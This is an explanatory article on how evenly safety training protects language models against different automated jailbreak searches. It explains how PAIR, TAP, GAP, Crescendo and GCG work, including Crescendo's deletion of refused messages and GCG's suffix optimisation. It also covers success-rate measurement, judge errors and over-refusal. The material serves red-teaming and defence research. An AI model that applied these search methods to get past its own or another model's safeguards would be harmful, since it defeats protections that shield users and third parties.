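# Why safety training may protect language models unevenly against different automated jailbreak searches

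## What does it mean for safety training to transfer between attacks?

Safety training changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what that training taught it to refuse. People write jailbreaks by hand, and researchers also build programs that search for them, which they call automated red-teaming. Some of these programs rewrite one request repeatedly, while others lead up to it over a conversation. A developer can train a model on the jailbreaks that one program finds, but the model may not then withstand the other programs.

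### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large sample of writing. This doesn't teach it which requests to refuse, so developers train it further, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the grades in the main method come from human annotators. Another model can supply the grades instead, or the developer can train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a framework for comparing attacks and defences, list all three approaches and note that they often leave a model with a refusal mechanism,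 in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how this worked for GPT-5, its 2025 model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, took their supervised examples from a reasoning model that had the written safety policy in its prompt. A judge model threw out the unsafe answers. GPT-5 then trained on the remaining answers, paired with prompts that no longer contained the policy. In the reinforcement stage each answer earned a reward

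r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it keeps to the policy, both between 0 and 1. A thorough answer to a request for a weapon has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it would have been. A refusal has s = 1, and it earns more if it gives reasons and offers a safe alternative than if it is curt.

The older approach rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse or comply, and Yuan and colleagues consider it brittle. In their example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. One pair of prompts can't show how common this is, but it illustrates a weakness that an automated search can exploit. A refusal may depend on how a request looks, which the search can keep changing.

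In adversarial training, developers try to close that gap by generating attacks against the model and training it to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish training on a fixed set of attacks from training in which the attacker keeps producing new attacks against the model as it changes. The second method takes far more computation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes a recent case in which OpenAI rewarded an attacker model, GPT-Red, for finding prompts that made defender models break higher-priority instructions, and then used those prompts to train GPT-5.6. This training targeted prompt injection, in which text is meant to override a model's instructions. Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking.

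All of these methods change the model itself. Developers also put filters around a model to screen its inputs and outputs. Mazeika and colleagues call these filters system-level defences, as opposed to model-level ones. When an attack on a finished product fails, the filters may have stopped it rather than the model's training.

### Attackers, targets, judges and success rates

Most automated searches share a loop, which *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes in its overview of red-teaming. An attacker model writes an attempt, the target (the model under test) replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker then receives the score and writes the next attempt. Each run of the loop has one goal, which is to get a specific piece of harmful help that the target should refuse. The search strategy is the rule for producing the next attempt from past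 ones. PAIR, TAP, GAP and Crescendo, the main searches discussed below, differ mostly in this rule.

A judge can be crude or elaborate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used three. The simplest counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model that checked whether the reply refused and, if it did not, how specific and convincing it was. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the judge is only a proxy for the real criterion, which is whether the reply was harmful in the relevant sense. They also note that the judge that guides a search can differ from the one that scores the final result.

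The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR, and two quite different quantities go by that name. The per-goal rate is

ASR per goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ all goals

and the per-attempt rate is

ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) defines both a per-goal and a per-attempt success rate, along with a third measure that counts a goal as lost if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. Suppose a search makes 20 attempts at each of 10 goals and succeeds exactly once on six of them. The same run then has a per-goal rate of 60% (6 of 10) and a per-attempt rate of 3% (6 of 200). The per-goal rate also rises with the number of attempts allowed, so it needs to be reported with the query budget.

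Published work uses both units. Nguyen and colleagues define ASR as a share of goals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of responses under attack that violate the benchmark's rules, and pairs it with the share of violating responses without an attack. This baseline is useful because if a model already complies with a tenth of plain requests, a 10% ASR may reflect no skill on the attacker's part.

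### Two things called transfer

In the jailbreak literature, "transfer" most often means taking a prompt that jailbreaks one model and trying it on another. Chouldechova and colleagues define a transfer attack as one developed on a system other than the target. Such attacks matter because anyone can download an open model and experiment on it in private. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attackers optimising prompts on open models such as Llama and Gemma, then sending the same prompts to larger commercial models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, found that the most transferable of the attacks it compared succeeded about 43% of the time on average when the prompt came from a different model.

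The other kind of transfer concerns protection. A developer trains a model to resist one attack, and then someone tries a second attack on the same model. Protection transfers to the extent that the training makes the second attack less successful. Developers want protection to transfer but don't want prompts to, which is one reason to distinguish the two kinds of transfer. The discussion from here on is about protection.

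Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers years before anyone studied it in chat models. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, asked when robustness to one type of image distortion carries over to another. They trained classifiers against five types of distortion at a range of strengths, then tested each classifier against 32 attacks drawn from the same five types. How well robustness transferred depended on which distortion was used in training and on the direction of transfer. Training against elastic deformation, which bends the picture, protected poorly against the other types, and at high strengths it made the classifier worse against all of them. Training against distortions with a limit on their total size worked better than training with a limit on the change to each pixel, giving slightly less protection against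 the per-pixel attack but more against all the others.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must trade robustness to some distortions against robustness to others. This may not hold for language models, because an attack on an image classifier changes pixels within a precisely defined limit, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Still, the image results show that transfer can be uneven or negative, and language researchers can reuse the experimental design.

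### Relative reduction and the transfer matrix

To compare protection against two attacks, one needs a measure that allows for their different starting points. Relative reduction does this:

relative reduction = 1 − (ASR after training ÷ ASR before training)

A value of 1 means that the attack no longer works, 0 means that training made no difference, and a negative value means that the attack works better than before. Luo and Han use the same quantity to score defences. A drop from 80% to 40% and a drop from 20% to 10% both give 0.5, although the first is 40 percentage points and the second is 10.

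A transfer matrix is a grid of these values, with a row for each attack used in training and a column for each attack used in testing. Kang and colleagues arranged their image results this way, with accuracies in the cells. The invented example below has two attacks, a search that rewrites a single prompt and a search that works through a conversation. The first table gives per-goal ASRs.

| | Rewriting search | Conversational search |
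|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 60% | 80% |
| After training against rewriting | 12% | 56% |
| After training against conversation | 15% | 16% |

Dividing each trained row by the top row, and subtracting from 1, gives the transfer matrix.

| | Tested on rewriting | Tested on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Training against rewriting | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Training against conversation | 0.75 | 0.80 |

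The diagonal cells, both 0.80, show how well the model resists the attack it was trained against. The other two show transfer to a held-out attack, meaning one not used in training. Training against conversation protects almost as well against rewriting (0.75) as against conversation itself, so transfer is close to even. Training against rewriting scores only 0.30 against conversation, so transfer is uneven. If the conversational search had still succeeded on 80% of goals after that training, the score would be 0, meaning no transfer. At 88%, it would be −0.10, the language counterpart of what Kang and colleagues saw with elastic deformation.

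Averaging across attacks hides these differences. The row for training against rewriting averages 0.55, the same as a row with 0.55 in both cells, yet the two models have very different weak points. Luo and Han average relative reductions over five attacks to rank defences, which is reasonable for that purpose, but assessing transfer requires looking at the individual cells.

Relative reduction is also unreliable when an attack rarely worked before training. With 50 goals, a fall from two successes to one gives 0.5, the same as a fall from 40 to 20, though the first could easily be luck. If the attack never worked, the formula divides by zero. A matrix of relative reductions should therefore be reported with the original ASRs.

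"Before" and "after" must refer to the same model, with safety training as the only change. Yuan and colleagues built such a pair by changing the type of safety training while keeping the architecture, the pre-training data and the amount of safety training fixed. They also compared two finished products, o3 and GPT-5, but acknowledged that these differ in many other ways. Most announcements about new models offer only the second kind of comparison. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and credited new training techniques. OpenAI may well be right, but successive products can differ in more than their safety training, so comparing them cannot fill in a cell of a transfer matrix.

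### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would score 1.00 in every cell, so its protection would transfer perfectly, but it would be useless. The matrix therefore needs an accompanying measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Luo and Han point to two public test sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OR-Bench.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports both figures for a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, to select and rescale. Its developers trained it on one kind of harmful example at a time:

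| Harmful examples in training | Average attack rejection | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three kinds | 96.6% | 10.1% |

GCG is an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise a string of tokens added to the request. The choice of training set made very little difference, and over-refusal barely changed, so a general rise in refusals does not explain why the narrow training sets did as well as the broad one. This looks like nearly even transfer, but the rejection figures are averages over attacks, and a model could average 96% and still be weak against one attack.

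Over-refusal and resistance to attack can also vary independently in commercial models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

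### Why developers need to know

Developers can train and test against only a few attacks, while users can try any. Purpura and colleagues recall an early case in which GPT-4 was vulnerable to harmful requests in languages with little text online, an attack that its safety training had not covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a game of cat and mouse, since developers need examples of a specific failure before they can train against it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training on diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense", though it also finds that developers' work on robustness has greatly raised the effort that a successful attack takes. Developers could get by with a few well-chosen training attacks if protection transferred evenly, but would otherwise need a new round of training for each new kind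 of search.

Transfer also affects how to interpret a passed safety test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set out a minimum standard for the safeguards of leading models on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI. They assembled 67 jailbreak components, which combine into more than 100 million variants, and tested a sample. They left all methods that adapt to the target's responses for a later version, and they state that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. The automated searches described above are among the omitted methods, so how much a pass shows about resistance to them depends on how far protection carries over from fixed attacks to adaptive ones.

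In the invented example, a developer who trained against the rewriting search and tested with the same search would measure an ASR of 12%, but a user who could run either search would succeed on at least 56% of the goals.

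## How do conversational, tree and graph searches differ?

PAIR rewrites a single prompt, while Crescendo builds up to its request over a conversation. TAP and GAP extend PAIR by trying several rewrites at once, and GCG uses the target's gradients instead of an attacker model. How far protection against one search should carry over to another depends partly on how similar the searches are, and their names and labels don't reliably show this.

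### Rewriting a single prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. PAIR runs the basic loop of attacker, target and judge with one prompt per step, and stops at the first jailbreak. Until then, it keeps every earlier prompt, answer and verdict in the attacker's context as the attacker writes the next prompt.

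Chao and colleagues describe the target as responding "without context or history", which means each prompt arrives as the first message of a new chat. A rewritten prompt therefore can't build on the target's earlier responses and has to contain everything the attack needs.

PAIR also runs several of these chains, called streams, in parallel without sharing information between them. With N streams of up to K steps each, the search sends at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams worked well and settled on 30 streams of three steps, or at most 90 queries per goal. At that setting, the attacker never has more than two failed attempts to learn from. Standard PAIR is therefore closer to trying many different first prompts, with a little correction, than to refining one prompt at length.

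### Branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) turned the chain into a tree in *Tree of Attacks*. Their search, TAP, has three settings. The branching factor b is the number of rewrites that the attacker makes of each surviving prompt, the width w is the largest number of prompts that can survive a round, and the depth d is the largest number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

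1. The attacker writes b new versions of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model deletes any version that no longer asks for what the goal asks for. These versions never reach the target.
3. The target answers each remaining version, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, the search keeps the w highest-scoring prompts and deletes the rest.

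Each branch inherits the record of the prompts it descends from, but nothing from other branches. TAP keeps these records separate so that the tree can follow different lines of attack, while pruning shifts effort to the promising ones. A single PAIR stream is TAP with b = 1 and no pruning. Garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, implements PAIR by running TAP with PAIR's settings.

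To find out what branching and pruning contribute, Mehrotra and colleagues removed each in turn and attacked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, with 50 harmful goals. The full search succeeded on 84% of them. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though they ran the search 40 times per goal, counted any success, and sent more queries in total than the full search did. Without the check that prunes off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and needed more than twice as many queries as the full search. The gap between 84% and 72% is only six goals and could be partly luck, but a plausible explanation is that off-topic prompts take up places among the w prompts kept at each step and can displace every prompt still aimed at the goal. Removing branching had three times as large an effect on the success rate, which suggests that the shape of a search affects its success independently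 of the number of attempts.

The settings also fix the most queries that a search can send. Take a branching factor of 5, a width of 3 and a depth of 5. The first round starts from one prompt and produces five versions. The search keeps three of these, and each yields five more, so every later round sends at most 15. Over five rounds the ceiling is

5 + 4 × 15 = 65 queries

before the off-topic check removes any. In general, the ceiling is the sum of b × min(bⁱ, w) over the d rounds, with i running from 0 to d − 1. Mehrotra and colleagues print this sum with one round too many, up to i = d. That would give 80 in this example, which is more than their own simpler bound of w × b × d = 75. Their experiments used a branching factor of 4 with a width and depth of 10, for which the corrected sum gives 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

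Most searches end well short of the query limit, and TAP averaged fewer than 30 queries per goal on seven of the nine models tested. But a search stops early only when it succeeds; otherwise it runs every round. Effective safety training will therefore tend to raise the number of queries a search sends, and the limit matters most for the best-protected models.

### Sharing what worked

A TAP branch can waste queries on an approach that has already failed in another branch, or miss one that nearly succeeded there. GAP, which Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) present in *Graph of Attacks with Pruning*, keeps TAP's branching and both kinds of pruning but adds a shared memory, a single list of the most successful lines of attack, sorted by score. Whenever the attacker writes new prompts, it receives the top entries from that list, whichever branch they came from. These links between branches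 turn the tree into a graph. Schwartz and colleagues used the settings of the worked example above (branching factor 5, width 3, depth 5) and gave the attacker up to ten stored successes. GoAT, a separate method with a similar name, which Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody (2025) describe in *Graph of Attacks*, uses the reasoning from several branches in each rewrite. By their account, it shares more between branches than GAP does.

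GAP also keeps its memory from one goal to the next as it works through a list, so it can reuse what succeeded on earlier goals. Schwartz and colleagues describe search trees that get smaller from goal to goal because the attacker no longer has to rediscover the same approach.

This makes GAP efficient, but it also makes its success rate harder to interpret. Shuffling the goals in a PAIR or TAP test should change the result only by chance. With GAP the order can matter, because GAP has no successful examples to use on a difficult goal that comes first, but up to ten if that goal comes last. Results on successive goals are therefore not independent, so the usual margin of error for a success rate, which assumes independence, is probably too narrow for GAP.

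The dependence could also distort a comparison before and after safety training. If training blocks the first few goals on the list, GAP reaches the later goals with few examples in its memory. It may then fail on some of them, even though the model would still have complied with the prompts that GAP would have produced with a fuller memory. The fall in GAP's success rate would then exceed the direct effect of the training. The fall could also be smaller than the direct effect, if one early success supplied an approach that worked on every later goal. Neither effect occurs in TAP. A tester could check for them by running GAP with the goals in several orders, or by emptying its memory after each goal.

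### Working through a dialogue

In PAIR, TAP and GAP, only the attacker's side has a memory, while in Crescendo the target has one too. Crescendo, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), opens with a harmless question on a related topic. Each later message builds on the target's last reply and moves slightly closer to the goal.

Russinovich and colleagues' automated version keeps two histories. The target's history is an ordinary chat, with the messages so far and the target's replies. The attacker's history contains the same messages, a summary of each reply and the judge's scores. In each round the attacker writes one message, and the target answers it with the entire chat in its context. Another judge then checks whether the answer was a refusal. If it was, the search deletes the message from the target's history but leaves it in the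 attacker's, so the attacker can avoid repeating the mistake while the target continues from a chat without the refusal. When they ran the attack by hand, they did the same thing by editing earlier messages, or started a new chat if the product didn't allow editing.

By default, a conversation lasts up to ten rounds, and the search holds ten separate conversations per goal. It can delete up to ten messages in each conversation. In the published algorithm, a deleted message still counts as a round, so the limit is 100 messages per goal.

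Other researchers have set different limits. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of adversarial conversations, ended an attack after eight turns or once the judge's score passed 0.8 out of 1, and allowed only two deletions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the name Crescendo for a much more rigid procedure. Its first four messages come from a prepared bank, its fifth is a multiple-choice question, and it can substitute at most two messages. A low success rate for a scripted version like this is weak evidence about how a version that composes each message in response to the last reply would perform.

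Russinovich and colleagues also tested how much the dialogue contributes. They took a three-message conversation that led Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, towards the mild goal of using a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability of the reply's first word.

| Message tested | What came before it | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Nothing | 36.2% |
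| Second | First exchange | 99.99% |
| Third | Second exchange only | 17.3% |
| Third | Both exchanges | 99.9% |
| Third, reworded to name the request outright | Both exchanges | Under 1% |

The last two rows differ only in the wording of the final message. The original referred to something in the target's reply, while the reworded version stated it explicitly. A follow-up experiment supplied the target's preceding reply one sentence at a time, and the chance of compliance generally rose as the reply grew longer. It still reached 100% with the most influential sentence removed, so no single sentence was responsible. This is one conversation about one mild goal on an old model, and the first word of a reply is a rough measure of compliance. But in this case, the attack depended heavily on text the target had written.

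### Following the gradient

PAIR, TAP, GAP and Crescendo need nothing more than the ability to send messages and read replies. GCG, or Greedy Coordinate Gradient, needs the target's weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Instead of asking a judge to score replies, it computes a loss:

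loss = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the target begins its answer with a fixed phrase accepting the request. A lower loss means that opening is more likely, and Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix, and shortlists 256 per position. It then draws 512 single-token changes at random from these shortlists, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. After 500 steps it has evaluated 256,000 suffixes. It carries forward only the current suffix, with no record of what failed earlier or why.

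GCG produces a single prompt with a suffix that usually has no natural meaning, which makes it easy for a filter to detect, as Mehrotra and colleagues note. One version of GCG optimises a new suffix for each goal and so treats goals separately. Another optimises one suffix for many goals, starting with one goal and adding another each time the suffix works on all the goals so far. Results from this second version are linked across goals, as GAP's are.

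### One prompt or a dialogue

The table compares the five searches at the settings their developers used.

| Search | Carried from one attempt to the next | New candidates per step | Discarded | Ceiling per goal | What the target receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Earlier attempts in the same stream | 1 per stream | Nothing within a stream | 90 queries | One fluent prompt |
| TAP | Earlier attempts in the same line of descent | 4 per surviving prompt | Off-topic prompts, then all but the best 10 | 340 queries | One fluent prompt |
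| GAP | As in TAP, plus up to 10 successes from any branch or earlier goal | 5 per surviving prompt | Off-topic prompts, then all but the best 3 | 65 queries | One fluent prompt |
| Crescendo | The conversation, plus the attacker's notes | 1 per conversation | Refused messages, from the target's history only | 100 messages | A dialogue that includes its own replies |
| GCG | The current suffix | 512 | All but the best suffix | 256,000 evaluations | The request and a string of tokens |

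The query ceilings represent different amounts of computation. A late message in Crescendo requires the target to process a whole conversation, while GCG only computes the probability of a short phrase. TAP and GAP also make many calls to the attacker and evaluator that a query budget excludes.

"Chain", "tree" and "graph" describe how the attacker explores, while "prompt" and "dialogue" describe what the target receives. Crescendo and PAIR both run separate chains, and someone could also build a tree of dialogues. If a model resists PAIR better than TAP, the difference is probably due to how the attacker explores, because both send the target the same kind of input. If it resists PAIR better than Crescendo, the dialogue is a plausible cause. A gap between TAP and Crescendo is harder to explain because they differ in both respects.

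The distinction also matters for training. A developer can save the successful prompts from PAIR, TAP or GAP and train the model to refuse each one. Saved Crescendo dialogues are harder to use because their replies came from one version of one model. After training, the model may answer the first message differently, which would change the rest of the search. Russinovich and colleagues point out this difficulty and propose running the automated search against the model itself, both for testing and for training. The developer also has to decide at which turn the model should start to refuse, because the early messages in a Crescendo dialogue are harmless and a model that learned to refuse them would refuse too much.

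### Two meanings of "conversational"

The usual terms obscure this. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR as relying on a conversation between attacker and target, but only the attacker has that conversation in its context. Purpura and colleagues class PAIR and TAP as multi-turn attacks, but in a subgroup of "iterative" attacks, which track earlier attempts without relying on a history with the target. They distinguish these from attacks such as Crescendo that exploit the conversation itself.

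Software documentation tends to drop that distinction. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a guide to its red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, lists TAP alongside Crescendo. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, from a toolkit for building AI agents, describes both PAIR and Crescendo as multi-turn, adaptive conversations. By contrast, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents a tool from the company Dreadnode, recommends TAP or PAIR for a first look at an unfamiliar model and Crescendo for models that resist single-turn attacks. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also contrasts a conversation with "a single clever prompt".

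A more reliable way to classify an attack is to check whether the target's context contains its own earlier replies when it gives the harmful one. If it does, the attack is conversational in the sense that matters for safety training. Crescendo meets this criterion, while PAIR, TAP and GAP, as their developers describe them, do not. A model could withstand a "multi-turn" test consisting only of TAP attacks without ever receiving a follow-up to one of its own answers.

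## How much unevenness comes from the measurement?

A model could gain the same protection against every search and still appear to resist some much better than others, partly because searches make different numbers of attempts. At their developers' settings, GAP stops at 65 queries per goal, PAIR at 90 and TAP at 340, so an improvement that stops GAP may not stop TAP.

### Equal protection, unequal scores

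Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in the other attempts. A search with k attempts fails only if all k of them fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes a chance of about 60% over 90 attempts. It also provides a null model for transfer, because it predicts how uneven the results would look if protection were perfectly even. Let training cut p from 0.10 to 0.03 for every search:

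| Attempts per goal | ASR before training | ASR after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 70% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 45.6% | 48% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 83.9% | 16% |

With 60 attempts, the search succeeded on nearly every goal before training, and it still has enough attempts to succeed on most afterwards. At the ceilings above, the same training would score 14% against GAP, 6% against PAIR and 0% against TAP, even though its effect on every attempt would be the same.

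The distortion mostly disappears when attacks rarely succeed. If training cut p from 0.001 to 0.0003, a 70% reduction, the ASR of a search with 60 attempts would fall from 5.8% to 1.8%, a 69% reduction. So differences in budget matter most for models that a search usually jailbreaks.

### Goals differ and searches learn

The null model assumes that all goals are equally hard, which is false. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request, for 159 harmful requests and several leading models. On each individual request, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny p and needed very many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since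 the attack succeeded on every request within the budget.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by drawing each goal's p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

ASR ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

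where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals have a p close to zero, so the ASR climbs slowly. With 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact curve and finds no clean power law, but it also attributes the curve's shape to variation across prompts.

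This variation changes the relative reduction in ASR. Suppose that half the goals have p = 0.20 and the other half are impossible. The average is still 0.10, and training that cuts 0.20 to 0.06 still lowers the average to 0.03. But with 20 attempts, the ASR falls from 49.4% to 35.5%, a relative reduction of 28% instead of 48%. With 60 attempts, the reduction is only 2%. Two searches with the same budget and the same average success per attempt can therefore get different scores only because one concentrates its successes on fewer goals.

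Attempts are also not independent. PAIR's successive prompts resemble one another, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail for the same reason. But PAIR also adapts to the target's replies, which should make later attempts better. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran single PAIR streams of one, two and three rounds on 100 goals, using three instruction templates for the attacker. The table compares their average ASRs with the formula's predictions from the one-round figure.

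| Target | One round | Two rounds (predicted) | Three rounds (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 40% (36%) | 59% (49%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31% | 57% (53%) | 67% (68%) |

Differences in difficulty between goals can only pull the average below the prediction, so the Mistral-7B results suggest that PAIR learned something. The formula is nearly right on Qwen3-0.6B. With 100 goals, chance could account for part of either gap.

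If a search depends on learning from replies, training that makes those replies less informative will reduce its success more than the fall in p would by itself. That would be a real difference in protection. The null model can't rule out such differences, but it shows how much unevenness to expect from the budget alone.

### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, the conditions of the attack and the rule for combining attempts into a result for each goal. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail this condition, however large the trial.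 The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must accurately measure its underlying probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison is a published result on Llama 2 13B, in which an attack that varies the target's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack drew eight replies at each of 49 settings and counted a goal as a success if the best of the 392 replies passed. GCG was scored on one reply per goal. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces on the way to its final one.

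They then drew 49 replies to each of 100 unaltered requests at every setting. The share of individual replies that succeeded stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of goals with at least one success rose a great deal with temperature, because more randomness lowered p for many goals while raising it slightly above zero for others. This is what one would expect from the differences between goals in the example above.

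Repetition alone is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, the best method scored 88% on that model and many scored below 60%. The judges were different, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that a search's ASR comes entirely from its strategy.

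Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the attack budget could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an open model, a rewriting search with up to 25 replies per goal succeeded on 64% of goals, compared with 32% for a fixed template with one reply. When both had at most five replies, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting search on 16%. The second setup also cut the rewriting search from five streams to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

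### Errors by the judge

Even with equal budgets, the judge can make protection look uneven. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. In their example, two models have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless replies from one model, but 76% and 16% from the other. A single accuracy figure would not reveal the problem.

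The same errors distort relative reductions. Suppose training cuts the true ASR of two attacks from 40% to 4%, a 90% reduction for both. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on the first attack, the measured reduction is 69%. If the second attack's replies are easier to judge and the FPR is 2%, its measured reduction is 85%, a gap of 16 percentage points that comes entirely from the judge.

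Nguyen and colleagues scored PAIR and GCG on Llama 2 7B with two judging methods and got very different results. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 50 goals and GCG on 34% according to a check for stock refusal phrases, but on only 8% and 18% according to a language-model judge. The gap was largest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online, which succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the phrase check and in four according to the language-model judge. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

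A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N on five open models, sometimes requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row to count a success. At temperature 0 the judge gave the same verdict every time, so this rule made no difference. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 cut Crescendo's ASR under the rule from 86% to 32%. PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, whether they required one verdict or ten, but a transfer score depends on the size of the gaps between attacks as well as their order.

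Searches that keep the best of many replies also accumulate false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 60 harmless replies 70% of the time. Many judges have much higher false positive rates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that compared several judges on 100 prompts and responses, found a rate of 23% for the judge used with GCG. The thesis uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it had the lowest rate.

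In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that four open models gave to plain requests and four attacks, including PAIR, GCG and Best-of-N. Four common automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies. These were unusually hard cases, because another automated judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies and people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The judges would presumably do better on a normal mix with many plain refusals, but a search that stops at its first flagged reply selects exactly these hard cases. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

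### Goals that are not harmful

The choice of goals also affects the result. Given the 160 requests mentioned above in unaltered form, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. Of the ten in the political activities category, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

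Such goals distort a before-and-after test. A well-trained model should keep answering harmless requests, which keeps the ASR up and makes protection look weak. If the model starts refusing them, its over-refusal counts as protection. Either way, comparing PAIR's result on one set of goals with Crescendo's on another mixes differences between the searches with differences between the goal sets.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

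1. Define exactly what the test should measure.
2. Choose quantities whose comparison would support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each test request would really count as a failure.
4. Report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack, and correct for them where they differ.

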